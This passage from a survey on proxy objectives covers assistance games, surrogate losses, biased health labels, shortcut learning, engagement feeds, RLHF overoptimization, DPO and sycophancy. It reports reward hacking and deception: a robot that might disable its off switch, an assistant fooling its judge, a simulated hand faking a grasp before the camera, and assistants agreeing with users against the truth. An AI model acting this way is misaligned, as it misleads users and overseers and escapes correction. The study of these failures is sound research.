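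The result also assumes that the robot aims to maximize the person's utility, that its beliefs allow for the possibility that its plan is bad, and that the person's decision is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

They defend the loss of deference in some cases. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler's decisions carry little information. This is a good reply when the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot may also be confident because its designers gave it a bad prior. If that prior gives the true utility a probability of zero, no number of attempts to stop the robot will correct this, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability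 from zero. Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful.

A prior can cause trouble well before it reaches certainty. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. At one point, a block at the side is the only correct move for the structure the person wants, while a block at the side or on top would suit another structure. A robot that expects an expert working alone thinks a side placement certain under the true goal and 50% likely under the other. If it starts with a belief b in the true goal, its belief after seeing the side placement is

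b / (b + 0.5(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot continues with the wrong structure. Whenever it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, the person can't prevent the mistake at that point. A robot that expects to be taught would infer the true goal from a block at the side, because someone who wanted the other structure would have put the block on top to make that clear. Some researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that it still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

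### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds, because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes more computation as the number of possible goals grows. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the assumption that the person is fully rational, but most studies still used about ten goals or fewer.

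In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. A person has the plan of a house, and an assistant helps to build the house without seeing the plan. Both receive 1 point for each correct block placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage it to stop the person from working so that it can place the blocks itself.

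Their own method trains a network to predict both the plan and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves. The model of the person also mattered. Simulated people who only maximized reward built much faster than real people, and those trained only to imitate recordings built too slowly. A combination of the two came closest to real people.

| With a simulated person | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
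|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26% |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. After a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others. These results are good evidence that the planning problem is manageable at a much larger scale. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a bad prior, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the plan defined success exactly.

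Other recent work lets the assistant ask questions. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a simulated robot had to infer goals without a list of possible ones. It made 4.1 mistakes per interaction when it could ask questions, or 3.1 with a larger language model, compared with 13.4 for an earlier Bayesian method. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language-model assistants that must decide whether a question is worth asking. In its tests, the assistant has an imperfect model of the user, which is closer to real use than a perfect one.

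Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in this way instead of on human ratings. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help over several messages, and another model would judge whether it had completed the task. An assistant that convinced the user it had finished would get no reward if the judge saw that it hadn't. The judge's verdict would still be a proxy, so an assistant might learn to fool the judge instead.

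## Losses and labels that stand in for the real aim, from 2006

A proxy can go wrong without an agent or a reward. A program that only sorts email or reads X-rays learns by minimizing a loss on labelled examples. Both the loss and the labels may be substitutes for what its designers want, though the best understood of these substitutes does work.

### A substitute with a proof behind it

Suppose a spam filter gives each email a score f and treats it as spam if the score is positive. Let y be 1 for spam and −1 for other mail. The *margin*, α = y × f, is positive when the filter is right. The designers want as few errors as possible, so the obvious loss is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise. But for many families of classifiers, finding the one with the fewest errors takes an impractical amount of computation. Gradient descent can't help, because a tiny change to the filter usually doesn't change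 the sign of any email's score, so the error count stays the same and can't be used to tell which direction is better.

Designers therefore minimize a *surrogate loss* that changes gradually with the margin. Three common ones are

logistic loss = ln(1 + exp(−α))

hinge loss = max(1 − α, 0)

exponential loss = exp(−α)

All three are convex, meaning a straight line between two points on the curve never goes below it. When the score is a weighted sum of features, this shape lets standard algorithms find the minimum efficiently.

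Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimizing a surrogate also minimizes errors. Let R be a classifier's error rate and R\* the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. Let S and S\* be the corresponding values of the average surrogate loss. They proved that

ψ(R − R\*) ≤ S − S\*

where the function ψ depends only on the surrogate. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so a classifier whose average loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has an error rate within 1 percentage point of the minimum. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), and the same gap of 0.01 allows up to 14 extra percentage points of error.

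For suitable surrogates, driving the loss to its minimum therefore drives the error rate to its minimum, whatever the data are like. Whenever one class is more likely than the other, a score on the wrong side must have a higher average loss than the best score. A convex loss meets this requirement exactly when it has a single, negative slope at a margin of zero, as all three losses above do. A kink at zero can break this guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to exp(−2α) for margins up to zero and exp(−α) beyond. Its average is lowest at a score of 0 both for an email that is 40% likely to be spam and for one that is 60% likely, so minimizing it does not determine how the filter should classify either email.

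The theorem applies to two classes and assumes an average over all possible emails and no limit on which classifier can be used. Real training falls short in three ways, which Maier and colleagues list as separate errors. The network may be unable to represent the best classifier, the training data are only a sample, and training stops before it finds the best version of the network.

When the loss is above its minimum, it can rank classifiers differently from the error rate. The log loss, which is the logistic loss written in terms of probabilities, equals −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose one classifier gives the true classes of three emails probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.49. Its mean loss is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.71)/3 = 0.24, and it gets one of the three emails wrong. Another gives 0.51 each time and makes no errors, but its mean loss is much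 higher, at 0.67.

Even then, the loss limits the error rate. Each error gives the true class a probability of 0.5 or less, and so a loss of at least 0.69, which means a mean loss of 0.24 rules out an error rate above 35%. Bartlett and colleagues show that every surrogate with the guarantee can set a similar limit when multiplied by a suitable constant.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

These results relate two ways of scoring predictions of the same label. They offer no protection if the label itself records the wrong thing.

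Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined such a label in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to choose patients. The algorithm in the study used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

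The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that gave automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest barriers to care, distrust of the health system and discrimination as possible reasons.

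A simulated correction replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

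| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was reasonably good at finding patients who ranked high on the other two measures, so a designer checking overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of measure. But that choice almost doubled the share of Black patients. The last figure is still well below the 46.5% from the simulated correction, but the simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, while an algorithm has to predict them.

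Cost had some justification as a label, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the whole industry used it. A health system that cared only about spending could defend the original algorithm, but one that wanted to help the sickest patients could not, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, it found the same bias, and a label that combined health with cost reduced it by 84%.

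### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

A classifier trained on a reasonable label may still learn an easier way to predict it than its designers intended. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both institutions and from Indiana.

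The measure of performance was the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing achieves 0.5. The network trained on both institutions reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on those from Indiana. It reached 0.805 on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

Much of the high combined score came from telling the institutions apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. More than 90% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the rest came from the NIH. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source, and it was right for over 99.9% of images from these two institutions.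 One clue was a metal token that technicians placed in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the source.

This alone doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used those clues. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on new images from those institutions and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, but the experiment is strong evidence that the network exploited the difference between institutions.

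Using the hospital as a cue reduced the loss because the hospital did predict the label in the training data. The designers wanted a network that worked elsewhere, and average loss on pooled data was a poor proxy for that. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes the same failure during the pandemic. Its models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems, and training on data from a single region did not prevent a large drop.

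Testing at other hospitals catches this kind of shortcut but may miss others. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

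Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that the companies' ranking algorithms therefore have to show people content that keeps them on the site and interacting with ads. The algorithms usually do this by predicting how each user will respond to each post. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

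Suppose a platform ranks posts by the predicted chances of a reply and a like, with a reply counting ten times as much. A post with a 10% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like scores 10 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.05. Another with a 1% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like scores 0.30. The first post ranks higher, even if most of the replies would be angry. The predictions may be perfectly accurate, but the platform is ranking posts by what people respond to rather than what they would choose to see.

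For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. Each user judged both sets, mixed in random order. The table shows how ratings of the algorithm's choices differed from ratings of the recent tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings ordinarily vary).

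| Users' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies, whichever side the author opposed | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

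The fifth row is evidence that engagement can be a fair but weak guide to what users prefer. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and those choices made them feel both happier and angrier. Among political tweets, though, users liked the algorithm's choices less than the alternatives. Twitter's randomized tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site, so a company looking only at usage would have considered it a success.

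A platform can observe clicks on every post but can survey users about very few, so it resembles Holmström and Milgrom's employer, who could measure only one of two tasks. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted instead of by clicks and similar behaviour, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. But most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are also a proxy if the aim includes healthy public debate. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced the hostility without adding more tweets from the user's own side. These feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with far more to choose from might get different results.

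William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a site that lets outsiders build feeds, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a feed ranked by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a feed of the newest posts before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. It did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The third feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, reduced exposure to toxic content, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

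The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds, attracted entries that added credible news, pushed toxic posts down or favoured posts with appeal across political divides. The organizers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied on three platforms for six months. The title of their summary gives the result: *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Together with the Bluesky results, this is good evidence that platforms could adopt a better proxy than engagement with little loss of engagement.

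Experiments of this length can still miss slow effects. Maier and colleagues point out that recommendations change what users do, which changes the data the algorithm learns from next. Milli and colleagues note that people who post may also learn to write whatever the ranking favours, and their posts then appear in everyone's feed, including those of a comparison group. However, earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about political opponents after up to three months.

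### Predicting the next word

Language models get their labels from text itself, so developers can use enormous amounts of text without labeling it by hand. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model reads part of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token (which may be a word or part of one). The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Predicting text well takes a great deal of knowledge. For example, a model that can multiply will do better at predicting what follows "17 × 24 =".

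The target, though, is what people write, not what is true or useful. Suppose that in some collection of texts, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 60% of the time and with "Canberra" 40% of the time. If the model gives Sydney a probability of p and Canberra the rest, its average loss is

−0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

This is lowest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), so p = 0.6 and the loss is 0.67. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 99% would have a loss of 2.77. Minimizing the spam filter's loss also minimizes its errors, but a language model with the lowest possible loss repeats a misconception as often as the texts do. The model may still have learned the right answer. If encyclopedias in the collection always give Canberra, the model can lower its loss by predicting Canberra whenever the preceding text looks like an encyclopedia.

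The loss also gives every word the same weight. For example, a passage of 100 words might include one that states the dose of a drug. One model gives each of the 99 ordinary words a probability of 0.50 and the correct dose 0.90, for a total loss of 68.7. Another gives each ordinary word 0.51 and the correct dose 0.20, for a total of 68.3. The second model has the lower loss, although it is much less likely to give a patient the correct dose.

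A model fresh from pretraining may not answer a question at all. If its training texts contain many lists of quiz questions, it is likely to continue with another question. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers, usually with the same loss, so that it learns to imitate those answers. But the loss still measures how closely the model matches each word of an example, when many differently worded answers might be just as good. To train on the quality of a whole answer, developers need a score for it, and one source of scores is human approval.

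## Rewards learned from human comparisons, from 2017

Most people can recognize a good backflip but could not define one mathematically. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two ways of teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. In the first, researchers spent two hours writing a reward function, which produced a flip that worked but looked clumsy. In the second, a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot flipped more elegantly than it had with the handwritten reward.

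*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out a method that, like inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from human behaviour. But people only choose between two outputs, so nobody has to demonstrate the task.

### From choices to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward predicted by a neural network, the *reward model*. A person compares pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

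Fitting the choices requires a formula that connects them to rewards. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, then

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = logistic(R₁ − R₂)

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With totals of 2 and 1, the person should choose the first clip 73% of the time. The loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they choose the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. Only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices, so the zero point of a learned reward is as arbitrary as that of a utility function.

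People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when one is clearly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. This limits the predicted probability that a person will choose a given clip to at most 95%, and one careless choice adds at most about 3 to the loss. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the choices and asked people to compare the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most, although selecting pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

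"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores. On the robotics tasks, reward models that predicted comparisons also worked much better than those that predicted scores. On Atari games, neither kind was consistently better.

Agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than a comparable learning algorithm trained on the game's own score. People gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, which shaped the reward without anyone having to design the shaping by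 hand.

### Endless rallies and a hand in front of the camera

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally repeated forever. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports a similar test, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new Atari agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score fell sharply.

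Collecting comparisons throughout training helps correct the reward model's errors. When the agent finds a behaviour that the model overrates, a person sees clips of it and can choose the other clip in the comparison.

Another of OpenAI's robots, a simulated hand, was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model predicted people's choices well enough, but the people were mistaken about what they saw. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The fix worked because the designers had noticed the mistake and knew what people needed to see.

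### Comparing answers instead of clips

Developers of language models adopted the method under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers. They then have it write two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. If w is the winning answer to a prompt and l the losing one, the loss for the reward model r is

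loss = −ln logistic(r(w) − r(l))

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

average of r(y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model from the first stage, and λ sets the size of a penalty for moving away from π₀. The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that movement:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all answers y

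Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each. If training raises A to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, and an unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. The divergence is larger when a policy always gives an answer that was rare in the starting model. If the starting model gave that answer once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

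The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

If A scores 1 point more than B and λ = 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those that people compared, where the reward model is most likely to be accurate, but it may not be enough.

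### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Measuring how far developers can optimize a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the winner. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and checked the gold scores of its answers.

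They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This leaves the model itself unchanged, but it changes which answers come out, by

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10. The other way was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

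best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in answer quality is d − 0.2d², where d measures distance from the starting model. The slope, 1 − 0.4d, is zero at d = 2.5, where the gain peaks at 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. At d = 5 the gain is 5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the answers are no better than before optimization. Reaching the peak means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, but losing the whole gain would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its formula peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 and returns to zero at d = 7.4.

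Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies reached higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all proxies, while β fell as proxy size increased. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not.

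A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's. Only two sizes were tested, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its grader deliberately, so this result is weak evidence about much stronger systems.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so developers cannot take a divergence limit that is safe for one method and apply it to the other.

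Regressional error, one of the four kinds of Goodhart failure, can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. If the errors are normally distributed, however, it cannot explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, because optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

The gold scores define what counts as a good answer, so the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels. When real people supply the labels, there is also a gap between the labels and what the developers intended, as with the hand and the ball.

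### What a hundred times more comparisons would buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results but could not fit a clean formula to the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If K is the largest KL divergence that the policy may use and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

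√(min{K, ln M})

The derivation treats the gold reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5σ above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2σ above. As the number of draws m grows, the average distance above the mean approaches σ√(2 ln m). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so a policy that uses them can't expect to do better than the best of those 2M answers. If only a share p of answers suits any given prompt, the limit is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

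The KL budget sets another limit. An inequality from information theory implies that, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so the gain is at most σ√(2K). Since both limits apply, the smaller one decides:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of this bound. The bound implies that developers should raise the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify adding about ln 100, or 4.6, to the budget.

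The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached.

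For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Replacing the best-of-n rule with a weighting of answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave similar results.

If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies it by

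√(ln 300,000 / ln 3,000) = √(12.6 / 8.0) ≈ 1.25

So a hundredfold increase in human effort gives about 25% more improvement, though the measured increase can differ because the fitted lines also include a constant.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the data are consistent with both √(ln M) and ln M, and ln M fitted slightly better when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better when the labels were clean. As in the earlier work, a model stood in for people. The comparisons were also fixed in advance, so the law doesn't show what developers could gain by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

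### Why a low training error is not enough

A reward model can be almost perfect on its training data and still badly mislead a policy trained on it. Suppose it scores every answer correctly except for one odd kind, which it overrates by 10 points. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 training answers, the model's mean squared error is 10²/10,000 = 0.01. A developer who tested it on fresh comparisons from the same source would find almost nothing wrong. But if a policy learns to give only the odd kind of answer, the model will overrate every answer the policy gives by 10 points.

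*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound on this damage that depends on two quantities: the reward model's error on its training data, and a coefficient C for how far the policy's answers have moved away from those data. A standard bound of this type is

average error under the policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error in training)

C = Σ (share of the policy's answers)² / (share of the training answers), summed over all kinds of answer

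In the example, C = 1²/0.0001 = 10,000, and √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which is exactly the error the policy encounters. A low training error limits the harm only if C is small too, and optimization tends to make C larger.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a limited guide to how a reward model will behave in use. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends collecting comparisons that cover the answers a policy is likely to give after optimization. This is difficult to do before optimization, when those answers are still unknown.

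Developers can instead train in rounds and collect fresh comparisons for each one. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The last term is the improvement over a single round. It grows by the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles. They had not tested this, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short. However, the survey by Wang and colleagues also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

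*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method for retraining the reward model without collecting new human feedback. As the policy changes, the method gives more weight to the existing comparisons whose answers the current policy would be likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, but reweighting cannot add information about answers that nobody compared.

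### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. The best known method is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

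loss = −ln logistic(λ ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − λ ln(π(l)/π₀(l)))

This contains only the language model's own probabilities. Ordinary gradient descent can minimize it, without any reinforcement learning.

Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, tried seven strengths of the penalty for diverging from the starting model, and had GPT-4 judge how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the models diverged further from the starting model. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse.

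The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. GPT-4's judgments are also a proxy, so the experiment is better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact point at which people would notice a decline.

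Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. A prompt has three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with anything. If the starting model gives all three equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model gives the first two answers equal probability. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% satisfy this, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%. The loss doesn't constrain the third answer's probability, so training may raise it although no one has judged that answer. Real datasets cover a minuscule share of possible answers, which leaves a great many unjudged answers whose probability could rise in the same way.

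### Agreeing with the user

People who rate answers may favour those that agree with them, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree when it shouldn't, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised arguments and poems more when users said they liked them, and less when users said they disliked them. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, even though they could identify the right poet if asked.

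Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

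Optimization can magnify an effect of that size. Suppose agreement raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. A reward model that learns this exactly gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 points. If two answers are otherwise equal and equally likely at the start, the best policy with λ = 0.1 gives the agreeable one about exp(0.24/0.1) = 11 times as often as the other, or 92% of the time.

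Reward models also respond to features of an answer other than agreement with the user. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also added a request for truthfulness to the conversation and scored answers with the same reward model. Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, selected more truthful answers with the request than without it. This suggests that the original scores sometimes favoured agreement over truth.

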